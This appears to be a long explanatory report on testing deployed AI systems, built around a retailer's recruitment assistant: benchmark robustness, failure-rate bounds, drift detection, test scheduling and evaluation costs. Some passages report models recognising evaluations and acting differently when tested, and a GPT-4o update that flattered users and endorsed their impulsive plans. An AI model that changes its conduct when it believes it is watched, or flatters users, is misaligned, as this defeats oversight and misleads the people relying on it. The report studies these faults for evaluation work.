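| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 38% | 66% |
| OpenAI o3 | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 46% |

GPT-5 could have seen some of the published questions in training, or learned which diagnoses are usually correct. GPT-4o scored low because it often refused to answer. If the concern is that models will give a confident diagnosis without a scan, GPT-4o did best despite having the lowest accuracy. The study's overall robustness score penalises a fall in accuracy in the first test and accuracy above chance in the second, so GPT-4o's refusals hurt its score in the first test and help it in the second.

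Another test swapped the image in 40 questions for one that made a different answer correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. The researchers suspect the models had learned to associate certain pictures with certain answers, but they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. Doctors' scores on both versions would help distinguish between these explanations.

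The evidence from reordering the answer options is weaker. After the reordering, GPT-5's score fell by 5.7 points without images and rose by 4.6 points with them. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as reliance on the format and attribute the gain mainly to chance or to help from the image. On 175 questions, these changes amount to ten and eight answers, so chance could plausibly explain both.

All six models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The study found modest improvement between generations, even in the stress tests. Its more lasting result is that a benchmark score can stay high after testers remove the information the benchmark is supposed to test.

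### What "no failure found" means

Suppose the chain fixes its assistant, simulates the deadline-day surge 300 times and finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

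The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, while *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* uses the exact formula for small samples.

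| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per 10,000 trials at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The chain's 300 clean trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1%. The bound can be higher if the trials are not independent. If the chain ran 30 scenarios ten times each, and repeat runs of a scenario always have the same outcome, there are only 30 independent results and the bound is 9.5%.

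The bound also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harm to ask how thoroughly they looked, and for how long they followed patients. If the chain's checks catch only half of wrongly scored applications, the failure rate could still be as high as about 2% after 300 trials with no detected failures. If each trial lasts an hour, the chain will miss failures that take four hours to develop, however many trials it runs.

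Running more trials under the same conditions does not show how a system will perform under different ones. The chain learns little about how its system handles 400 applications an hour from clean trials at 200. Persistent attackers are a particular problem, since an attack that works on 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

Stress testing can be worth paying for even though a clean result proves little, because a single failure can be enough to show that a system needs fixing. The fix may not need thousands of trials to support it. The chain could add a rule in ordinary software that blocks any score when the CV text is empty. Engineers can check such a rule directly, which is cheaper and more convincing than 3,000 surges without a failure.

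Behaviour that no simple rule can control is even harder to predict, because recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that influence a choice. Such suspicion does not necessarily make a model look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the description was correct.

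## Why testing recurs after release, and how often to test

Suppose the recruitment assistant passes its tests in September and goes live. A year later, those results may no longer describe the assistant that applicants use.

### What makes an old result lapse

| What changes | Example | Does the chain hear of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Applicants for Christmas jobs ask about temporary contracts | Only if someone reads the messages |
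| Right answers | The chain raises its starting pay | Yes, though the people who run the tests may not |
| The model | The developer updates or withdraws it | Sometimes |
| Instructions and tools | Staff add a line about tone or connect a shift calendar | Yes |
| Users | The chain starts to hire warehouse workers through the assistant | Yes |
| The test itself | Staff edit the instructions until the assistant answers all 500 questions | Only if it has kept some questions back |

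The chain has the least control over the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked four language models in September 2025 whether, and how much, to invest in an invented start-up, changing only the founder's name and university. By September 2026, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used.

The fourth model, GPT-4.1, still ran under the same date-stamped name and received the same prompts. In 2025, it offered founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more than founders with White American names. A year later, that gap was zero, and its premium for founders from elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 standard deviations to 0.37.

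The change in the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, since a joint test of nine such effects gave a p-value of 0.005, but no single effect passed the strictest test on its own. Facchini also repeated the 2026 run after five weeks to measure ordinary variation in the results. Six of the nine effects moved less than half as much in those weeks as they had over the year, while the changes in the other three could be ordinary variation. One weakness is that the 2025 software did not record which model version had answered.

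All four successor models also differed from the ones they replaced. DeepSeek's old model funded founders from elite universities at a rate 7 percentage points higher than other founders, and gave them much larger sums. With the new model, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points, while the difference in sums shrank. But every model favoured founders from elite universities in every run, so an auditor can use an old result to decide what to look for, even if its figures are out of date.

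Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, in documents they can edit at any time. A company that tests once a year could therefore lose its model, or get a different one, between tests.

### Two kinds of drift

In data drift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same. When students start asking about Christmas jobs, the assistant gets different questions, but the hiring policy has not changed. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and right answers changes. If the chain raises its starting pay, last month's correct answer to a question about pay is now wrong. Concept drift can also affect application scores. Once most stores have self-checkouts, experience on a till may be a weaker predictor of who will do the job well.

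The chain needs to add questions to its test suite after data drift and update the answers to existing questions after concept drift. If it doesn't update the answers, the suite will mark out-of-date replies as correct.

Data drift is easier to detect automatically, because software can compare inputs without knowing the right answers. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a course chapter, describes four steps: choose two periods, summarise the data from each, measure the difference, and check whether chance could explain it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is one way to do this. For example, the chain could use it to compare the word counts of 400 messages from September with those of 400 from November.

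| Message length | September | November | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 words | 20% | 27% | 7 points |
| Up to 20 words | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| Up to 40 words | 75% | 84% | 9 points |
| Up to 80 words | 95% | 97% | 2 points |

The test uses the largest gap at any length, which is 15 points here. For two samples of 400, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds

1.36 × √(1/400 + 1/400) ≈ 9.6 points

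Users' messages have become shorter, so the software raises an alarm. Someone still has to check whether the assistant's answers have got worse, because it may answer short questions just as well.

False alarms are common with this method. At the 5% level, about one check in 20 raises an alarm when nothing has changed. If the chain tracks ten properties of its messages every week, it makes 520 checks a year and can expect about 26 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce them but would also miss more real changes. Very large samples can also raise alarms over differences that don't matter, since a gap of 1 point is enough with 40,000 messages from each period.

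The test also misses the pay rise, since applicants' messages look the same before and after it. To detect concept drift, someone has to compare answers with the current policy. Checking accuracy alone is not enough either. The course chapter cites a 2024 study by Kore and colleagues in which overall accuracy did not reveal a large shift in the data caused by COVID-19, but a drift detector did.

Accuracy is also hard to measure once a system is live. Rao and colleagues list missing ground truth as a barrier to monitoring, and cite research that found correct labels are often late, expensive or never available. A recruiter can check an answer about shifts the same day, but it takes months to learn whether a new employee does the job well. In the meantime, the chain can watch for indirect signs, such as how often recruiters overrule a score or applicants repeat a question. These signs can mislead,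 because recruiters who trust the assistant too much will seldom overrule it.

### Five routines

After changing the system, the chain runs a regression test. It puts the same 500 questions to the old and new versions, lists the questions whose results changed, and has someone read those answers. It releases the new version only if the number of new failures stays within a limit set beforehand. To detect changes the developer makes, the chain should request a dated model version and record which version produced each reply. This can still miss changes, since GPT-4.1's results changed under a dated name. The chain could also run a short set of 50 questions every day. The margin of error would be about 11 points, so this would catch a large decline but not a slight one.

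Prepared questions cannot cover everything, so a cautious company follows them with a limited release. The chain might give the new version to 5% of applicants and keep the old one for everybody else. If it picks the 5% at random and compares the results, the limited release is also an A/B test. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive each week and 500 go to the new version. The chain needs about 1,100 scored answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%. Collecting that many from the new version takes a little over two weeks. For application scores, it would be fairer to have both versions score the same applications and use only the old version's scores, so that random assignment doesn't affect who gets an interview.

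Companies that release often may want to skip the A/B test when the prepared tests look good. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) argues that they should still A/B test a random share of these releases, to check that good test scores still predict good results with users. In a simulation where the scores stopped predicting those results, checking 40% of releases revealed the problem in 96% of runs. The checks ran alongside the releases and did not delay them.

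Scoring sampled traffic is the main routine for the rest of the year. Each week, the chain draws 200 real conversations at random and removes personal details. Recruiters or a judge model then score them. If 80% of the answers are correct, the weekly margin of error is about 5.5 points, and pooling four weeks of samples reduces it to 2.8.

A change in reviewers can look like a change in the system. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that holds live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches. One reviewer scored part of every batch. A second joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower on average. The raw average stayed almost flat over the five months, which hid an improvement in the agent of 0.53 standard deviations after adjustment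 for the reviewers.

Zhang and Esposito could make that adjustment because the two reviewers had scored the same batches. A single correction for strictness would not have been enough, since the second reviewer was harsher about delays but reported fewer critical failures. The chain should therefore have two people score the same part of each week's sample. When it replaces its model judge, it should have the old and new versions score the same part of the sample too, because the new version may be stricter or more lenient.

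A scheduled full test repeats the whole suite, including the robustness, fairness and stress tests, even if nobody knows of any change. This is worthwhile because performance can change without a recorded change to the system. The interviewing agent's largest improvement, for example, came in late May, seven weeks after the last recorded change to the live system. Zhang and Esposito could not tell whether engineers had changed a setting without recording it, the supplier had updated the model, or the interviews themselves had changed. The share of interviews for software jobs had risen from 17% to 27% that spring.

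The last routine follows an incident. If the assistant tells applicants the wrong closing date, the chain first restores the last good version or switches that function off. It then reproduces the fault, searches stored conversations to find when it began, and contacts the people affected. Finally, it adds the case and several similar ones to the regression suite.

Few studies show how well such routines work in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 used stored data or a controlled setting, and only nine tested the method or tool on a live system. Most of the evidence on generative AI came from outside academic research and included vendors' own claims.

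### Two faults that tests missed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Before the release, the results of the company's prepared tests generally looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive.

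OpenAI's tests before release did not measure sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it would have measured users' approval more precisely. Approval was part of the problem, since OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company also thinks that several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have caused the behaviour in combination.

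The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Engineers changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a few days were enough to expose many of them to the problem. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over such behaviour even if A/B results were good.

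Anthropic took much longer to find its faults later that year. *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces weeks of complaints about Anthropic's Claude models to three bugs in the systems that run them. The first bug appeared on 5 August and initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributes traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared.

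The other two bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word. Engineers thought they had fixed the cause of this bug, so they removed an older workaround that had been hiding it.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and limited releases all missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer still passes. The early routing error would also have been very hard to detect in an average score. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the score would have fallen by less than 1 point, and detecting a 1-point difference can take about 25,000 questions per version. The fault also affected users unevenly, which an average wouldn't show. Once the system had sent a user to the wrong server, it was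 likely to send that user's follow-up requests there too.

Users complained, but their reports varied by platform, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live systems.

Faults still reached Claude Code the following spring. The bug that kept clearing the agent's reasoning lasted 15 days, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions. For changes that might reduce quality, it has added gradual releases and "soak periods", in which it monitors a change before continuing the release.

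### A simple rule for how often to test

Rao and colleagues list how often a company should test as an open question. One participant in their workshops asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They also leave open whether testing should follow a fixed schedule or respond to particular events.

A simple model at least shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a full test costs c dollars and the chain runs one every T years, so it spends c/T a year on testing. Faults arise r times a year, and each costs h dollars per year until a test finds it. If a fault is equally likely to start at any time between two tests, it lasts T/2 on average before the next one. The yearly cost is then

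c/T + rhT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where the slope, −c/T² + rh/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(rh))

Suppose a test costs $2,000 (an invented figure) and the assistant develops four faults a year, each costing $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The best interval between tests is then √(4,000/1,460,000), or 0.052 years, about 19 days.

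| Days between tests | Testing per year | Losses per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $104,000 | $14,000 | $118,000 |
| 19 | $38,000 | $38,000 | $76,000 |
| 30 | $24,000 | $60,000 | $84,000 |
| 91 | $8,000 | $182,000 | $190,000 |
| 365 | $2,000 | $730,000 | $732,000 |

The chain doesn't need to test exactly every 19 days. Compared with that schedule, testing monthly costs only about 10% more, while testing yearly costs nearly ten times as much.

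The rule comes from research on inspecting machines. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) starts from a well-known model by Barlow and colleagues in which only an inspection can reveal a failure, and inspections take no time, never make mistakes and do no damage. When the failure rate is constant, the paper's approximate solution is the same square root. This solution relies on a step given in *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, that a failure lasts half the interval between inspections on average. The machine model ends when an inspection finds the failure, whereas the chain repairs its assistant and carries on, but this makes little difference if faults are much rarer than tests.

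### Tests that miss faults or raise false alarms

Suppose each test has only a 50% chance of finding a fault that is present. Finding a fault then takes two tests on average, so the fault lasts an average of half an interval before the first test plus one whole interval after it, or 1.5T. The yearly cost becomes c/T + 1.5rhT, and the best interval falls to √(c/(1.5rh)), about 11 days. Kaio and Osaki's formula for imperfect inspections gives the same result. The total cost rises from about $76,000 to $132,000 a year, so a test that finds every fault would be worth up to $56,000 a year to the chain.

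This calculation assumes that the next test may catch a fault that today's test missed. That is reasonable if each test draws a fresh sample of questions, but OpenAI could have repeated its tests every day without finding sycophancy. If the chain's suite can never detect half the kinds of fault, only two detectable faults arise each year, and the best interval between tests lengthens to 27 days. The chain should then spend its money on new kinds of test instead of more frequent testing.

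False alarms also make testing more expensive. If one test in 20 raises a false alarm that costs $10,000 to investigate, the average cost per test rises to $2,500, and the interval between tests grows from 19 to 21 days. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves a more general version of the problem, in which tests can be wrong and take time.

### When performance wanders

In the model, a fault starts at a definite moment, but a system can also get better or worse gradually. Zhang and Esposito derive a similar rule for this case and trace its logic to Duncan's 1956 work on quality control in factories. They assume the agent's reliability changes randomly, with a variance of q per week. When sampling error is small, the best interval is √(2c/(κq)), where κ is the weekly cost of each unit of uncertainty about the agent's current reliability.

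The researchers did not know the interviewing agent's c or κ, so they calculated how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. In a typical week, reliability moved by 0.086 standard deviations for reasons not recorded in the change log. The variances of independent weekly movements add, so the figure for five weeks is √5 × 0.086, or 0.19. Including the uncertainty left after the last evaluation, the total was about 0.20, as large as the biggest change the researchers had seen around a software release. After five weeks without an evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether a change of that size had occurred.

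The five-week figure is a rough estimate, with a plausible range of 1 to 21 weeks. Most of the unexplained movement was a single jump in May, which doesn't fit the idea of steady wandering well. Another company should estimate its own figure instead of using this one.

### Where the rule needs care

A company seldom knows r or h when it starts. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026), which deals with the related question of when to retrain a model, recommends writing down rough costs, then halving and doubling them to see whether the decision changes. The square root makes the interval fairly insensitive to errors in r or h. If faults are twice as common as the chain thinks, the best interval is 13.5 days, but testing every 19 days costs only 6% more.

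A year without known faults gives little reassurance. By the rule of three, it is compatible with a rate of up to three faults a year, even assuming the chain would have detected them. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also provides a schedule that limits the worst-case cost when failure probabilities are unknown.

Faults are also more likely just after a change, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose three of the assistant's four yearly faults come from the chain's own changes, and a regression test catches each of them before release. The scheduled tests then have only one fault a year to catch, and the best interval between them grows from 19 to 38 days.

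Some evidence supports acting when a need appears instead of on a fixed schedule, though it concerns retraining rather than testing. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared several policies over nine years of data, using the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Policy | AUC | Cost in points |
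|---|---|---|
| No changes | 0.608 | 0 |
| Act when drift appears | 0.641 | 12 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 45 |

Acting on drift cost 73% less than yearly retraining and kept about three-fifths of the gain. But the points cover only retraining and smaller corrections. The chain would also have to pay for the measurement needed to notice the drift, so the result does not show that it could do without regular tests. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) also treats retraining as a scheduling problem, and stops adding retrainings once the cost of another would exceed its largest possible gain.

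The rate r should include only faults that would stay hidden without a test. If the assistant stops replying, applicants will ring the stores within hours, so the date of the next test hardly matters. But complaints are an unreliable substitute for testing. They revealed the sycophantic update within three days, but Anthropic took weeks to connect them with its routing error. Rejected applicants are even less likely to complain about a wrong score, because they don't see how the assistant scored anyone else.

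The rule works poorly for rare disasters. A fault that occurs once a century and costs $400,000 a day has the same rh as the four ordinary faults, so the formula again gives 19 days. But the formula considers only average cost, and the chain might not survive that one fault. Some disasters also do all their harm at once. If the assistant sends one applicant's medical details to another, a test the next morning is too late to prevent the harm. The chain needs controls that prevent such messages, and it needs to stress-test those controls before release.

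The result also depends on whose losses count. The chain may estimate that a scoring fault costs it $1,000 a day in wasted interviews and missed recruits. If wrongly rejected applicants lose another $3,000 a day in wages, h is four times as large and the best interval is under 10 days. A company that counts only its own losses will test too rarely from the applicants' point of view, which is one argument for intervals fixed by law.

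Finally, in the model, the chain repairs a fault as soon as a test finds it. Zhang and Esposito point out that an evaluation has no value if nobody can act on it. The interviewing firm got new results about every two weeks but changed its live system only three times in five months, which suggests that repairs limited its progress more than a lack of information did. If the supermarket chain takes 30 days to repair each fault, the delay costs it $120,000 a year, more than the tests and the undetected faults combined. More frequent tests would not reduce that cost, so the chain would do better to speed up its repairs.

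## What one evaluation costs

The best interval between tests depends on what one test costs, and so far the chain has used an invented figure of $2,000. It can replace that guess with an estimate built from parts:

cost = cases × repeats × (model use + model judge + computing environment) + human review + a share of building the suite

The chain pays for the items in brackets on every run. Model use is the provider's charge for running the assistant itself, and environment is the cost of the computers an agent needs to run code or browse websites. The cost of human review depends on how many outputs people read. The chain builds the suite only once and spreads that cost across evaluations.

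### How providers charge for tokens

In English, a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Providers charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. On most current models, an output token costs five or six times as much.

Along with an applicant's question, which may be only ten words long, the assistant sends the model its instructions, pages of hiring policy and perhaps the application. Suppose this comes to 20,000 input tokens, or about 15,000 words, and the model writes 2,000 tokens, including any reasoning before its reply. A judge then reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500.

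The chain runs each of its 500 questions three times, for a total of 1,500 runs. These quantities are illustrative, but the prices are what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5 in October 2026, which was $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant reads | 20,000 × $5/1,000,000 | $0.1000 |
| Assistant writes | 2,000 × $25/1,000,000 | $0.0500 |
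| Judge reads | 3,000 × $5/1,000,000 | $0.0150 |
| Judge writes | 500 × $25/1,000,000 | $0.0125 |
| One run | | $0.1775 |
| All runs | 1,500 × $0.1775 | $266 |
| Human review of a tenth of the outputs | 150 × $5 | $750 |
| Total | | $1,016 |

Human review accounts for about three-quarters of the cost, although reviewers read only one output in ten. Reviewing all 1,500 would cost $7,500. If the judge agrees with a person around 90% of the time, the smaller sample is enough to estimate that rate to within about 5 percentage points.

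The table leaves out the cost of building the suite. If each question costs $10 to write and check, the suite costs $5,000, or $250 per evaluation if the chain uses it 20 times. That brings the total to about $1,270. The rest of the assumed $2,000 would have to pay for the robustness, fairness and stress tests.

The next table keeps the same token counts and changes only the model, which serves as both assistant and judge. It uses autumn 2026 list prices from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *Pricing*.

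| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | 1,500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $107 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $213 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $266 |
| GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $533 |

The newer Opus 5.5 costs a fifth less than Opus 5. Models also differ in how much they write, so the chain should run 20 or 30 questions on each and compare the token counts before relying on a price list.

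### Why agents cost more

An agent usually resends its whole history to the model at every step. Suppose it starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents, and each step adds 2,000.

| Steps | Total input tokens | Cost at $5 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $0.05 |
| 10 | 190,000 | $0.95 |
| 20 | 580,000 | $2.90 |
| 40 | 1,960,000 | $9.80 |

Going from 20 steps to 40 more than triples the cost. Caching, which lowers the price of input the model has recently processed, reduces this increase. Anthropic charges 10% of the normal input price for cached text on Opus 5 and 5% on Opus 5.5.

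The same pattern appears in measured costs. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 tasks, such as repairing a climate-data program or reproducing a published experiment. If every step took equally long and added the same amount of text, the first, second and third hours would account for about 11%, 33% and 56% of the input. Their actual shares of spending were 18%, 31% and 51%.

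### Measured costs

HELM, which Stanford University released in 2022 to test 30 language models in 42 scenarios, provided one of the first detailed accounts of evaluation costs. Hugging Face reports that charges per model ranged from $85 for a small OpenAI model to $10,926 for a large AI21 model. Models that the researchers ran themselves took 540 to 4,200 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs). The whole project cost roughly $100,000.

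*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* applied the same approach to agents in 2025. It spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, an average of $1.84 per run, covering nine models and nine benchmarks in programming, science, web browsing and customer service. The cost per run varied widely. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, analysed the leaderboard's later data and found that one programming task cost from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 on a high reasoning setting. A full pass, meaning one attempt at every task in a benchmark, had a median cost of $22 for the airline tasks and $276 for the web tasks.

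More recent figures come from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that runs different models in the same programming agent. Shi, Sun and colleagues collected the index's costs for one pass in June 2026 (*EarlyEval*, 2026).

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude 5 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | $64 | $300 | $674 | 54 |
| SWE-bench Verified | $935 | $760 | $715 | 500 |
| SWT-bench | $810 | $460 | $735 | 500 |
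| GAIA | $297 | $122 | $1,305 | 165 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 | 517 |
| All five | $2,747 | $3,095 | $5,699 | 1,736 |

No model is cheapest on every benchmark. Claude costs the least on SWE-bench Verified but more than ten times as much as GPT-5.5 on GAIA. The number of tasks is also a poor predictor of cost, since Claude's 54 tasks on Commit0 cost nearly as much as its 500 on SWE-bench Verified. Cost also depends on the agent. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) gives a cost of $225 for SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.2 Codex, an older OpenAI model for programming.

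A general index combines several benchmarks, so one result can cost thousands of dollars. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of running its Intelligence Index at about $4,800 for Claude Opus 4.7 on its highest setting. GPT-5.5 on a medium setting got the same score for about $1,200, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for about $900.

The index has since changed. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives an average cost of $6.24 per task for that model. Running the index took 1.68 billion input tokens and 54.3 million output tokens. At OpenAI's standard prices, the output would cost about $2,700. The input would cost $16,800 at the full price but only about $1,700 if all of it came from the cache, so the total is between about $4,400 and $19,500.

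PaperBench is expensive because its agents have to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, with 12 hours on a GPU for each. Hugging Face puts the model charges at about $400 per paper for an agent built on OpenAI's o1, or $8,000 in all. Scoring adds $1,320, and GPU time brings the total to roughly $9,500. OpenAI's cheaper version, which checks the code without running it, costs about $4,200.

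### Judges, machines and people

The judge accounts for about 15% of the model charges in the chain's example and 14% of the PaperBench bill, but its share depends on which model is used. PaperBench's judge, o3-mini, costs $66 per paper to check hundreds of criteria. Hugging Face estimates that o1 would cost about $830 per paper for the same work, or $16,600 for all 20, twice as much as the agent. The chain could afford a panel of three judges, which would raise its judging cost from $41 to $124.

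The environment adds very little to the cost of the chain. OpenAI rents a small container, an isolated space for running code, for $0.03 per 20 minutes, so one session for each of the 1,500 runs would cost at most $45. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the cost of the tokens in the results.

Hardware accounts for more of the cost when an agent has to train or run models of its own. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents try to make language models run faster. A full evaluation takes 12 two-hour runs on a powerful GPU, and at $1.99 an hour the GPU time costs $47.76. The total cost is between $70 and $1,650, depending on the agent's model, so the GPU accounts for between 3% and about two-thirds of it. In MLE-Bench, agents have 24 hours for each of 75 data-science competitions, and Hugging Face attributes $2,700 of a $5,500 bill to GPUs.

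*Video2World* (2026) is closer to the usual pattern. Running nine methods on 222 cases cost about $9,700 in model charges, and scoring the results took 286 GPU-hours. Even at InferenceBench's price for a more powerful processor, those hours would have cost less than $600.

Published costs seldom include staff time. Before *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* standardised its software, setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week. At $50 an hour, a 40-hour week would cost $2,000, far more than the median cost of one pass on any benchmark in Ndzomga's table. A buyer who plans to run a public benchmark once may therefore spend more on an engineer than on tokens.

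### Scaffolds and spending limits

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* gives a striking comparison of two web agents on the same 300 tasks.

| Scaffold and model | Correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | $1,577 |
| SeeAct with GPT-5 (medium) | 42% | $171 |

The first agent cost nine times as much. The paper attributes this to the scaffold, but the agents also used different models. Claude Sonnet 4 cost 2.4 times as much as GPT-5 per input token and 1.5 times as much per output token. If neither agent benefited from caching, the Claude agent must have used roughly four to six times as many tokens. The comparison does not separate the scaffold's effect on token use from the model's. The two-point difference in accuracy amounts to about six tasks, so chance could explain it.

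Comparisons that keep the model the same are better evidence about scaffolds. The leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold was cheaper than one designed for the benchmark in 20 of 24 such comparisons. It was also usually less accurate. On a set of software problems, the specialised scaffold was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons.

Most models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason and therefore how much they write. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that on one set of professional tasks, Claude Opus 5 used about eight times as many output tokens at maximum effort as at low effort, and did much better. But in 21 of 36 comparisons in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a higher reasoning setting gave the same or lower accuracy.

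METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, describes an agent's score as a function of what the tester spends, so a score should be reported with the spending limit used. The limit hardly matters if the score stops rising early, but if it keeps rising, testers with different budgets may report different scores for the same agent.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the first hour produced 58% of the successes across all models, at 18% of the total cost. A one-hour limit would have saved most of the money, but it would have moved Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 from fourth place to ninth, because that model works slowly and solves many tasks late. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, solved 34 of its 36 tasks within an hour. These figures come from cutting off three-hour runs after one hour, and METR points out that an agent that knows it has only an hour may choose a different strategy.

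Much of the money spent on long tests goes to tasks the model fails to solve. For every model in the experiment, at least 83% of spending went to tasks it never solved, because an agent stops when it solves a task but otherwise continues until time runs out. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on a task it solved and $664 on one it did not. A weak agent can therefore cost more to test than a strong one at the same token price.

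### Estimates and invoices

Li and colleagues estimate that running their whole benchmark costs $285 for Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 for GPT-6 Astra. The estimates use token counts and list prices, with no discount for caching. An agent that resends its history could get most of its input at the cached price, which for Astra is a tenth of the normal price, so the actual cost could be several times lower.

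The paper's figure of $68 per task for GPT-5.6 Sol looks too low. The model used an average of 33.5 million tokens per task, which would cost at least $134 at OpenAI's September price of $4 per million input tokens. At list prices, Astra would cost about three times as much as Sol, rather than nearly six times. Astra would still cost about $20,000 more in total for solving 37 tasks instead of 32, and the difference in tasks solved may be chance because each model attempted each task once.

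Other researchers treat caching differently. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) includes caching in its cost estimates for agents but not for judges. Artificial Analysis (2026) began including cached prices in its index costs in June 2026. Two published costs for the same model may therefore differ several-fold even if the agents did the same work. A careful report would give token counts by type so that readers could apply their own prices.

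Published totals may also leave out spoiled runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found, after paying for its evaluations, that one airline scaffold contained examples from the benchmark itself, and had to discard those results. The chain should expect to repeat some runs, for instance after finding an error in its answer key or a fault in its test software.

### The price of repeats

Repeats multiply everything in the formula's brackets. Running each task eight times would raise the cost of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* from $40,000 to $320,000, and the cost of evaluating a single agent on PaperBench to about $76,000. For the chain, going from three repeats to eight would raise model charges from $266 to $710, but the total would rise by less than 50% if people still read 150 outputs.

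Cost affects how many times researchers repeat an evaluation. *OSWorld-Pro* ran each agent once, following the practice of an earlier benchmark on which a pass can cost thousands of dollars. It ran each judge once too, after early trials in which three runs differed by no more than 0.6%. Repeats are easier to afford on a small suite. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, has 47 simulated cases. Running each case three times with DeepSeek V4 Pro takes 141 runs at about $1.44 each, or $202 in total.

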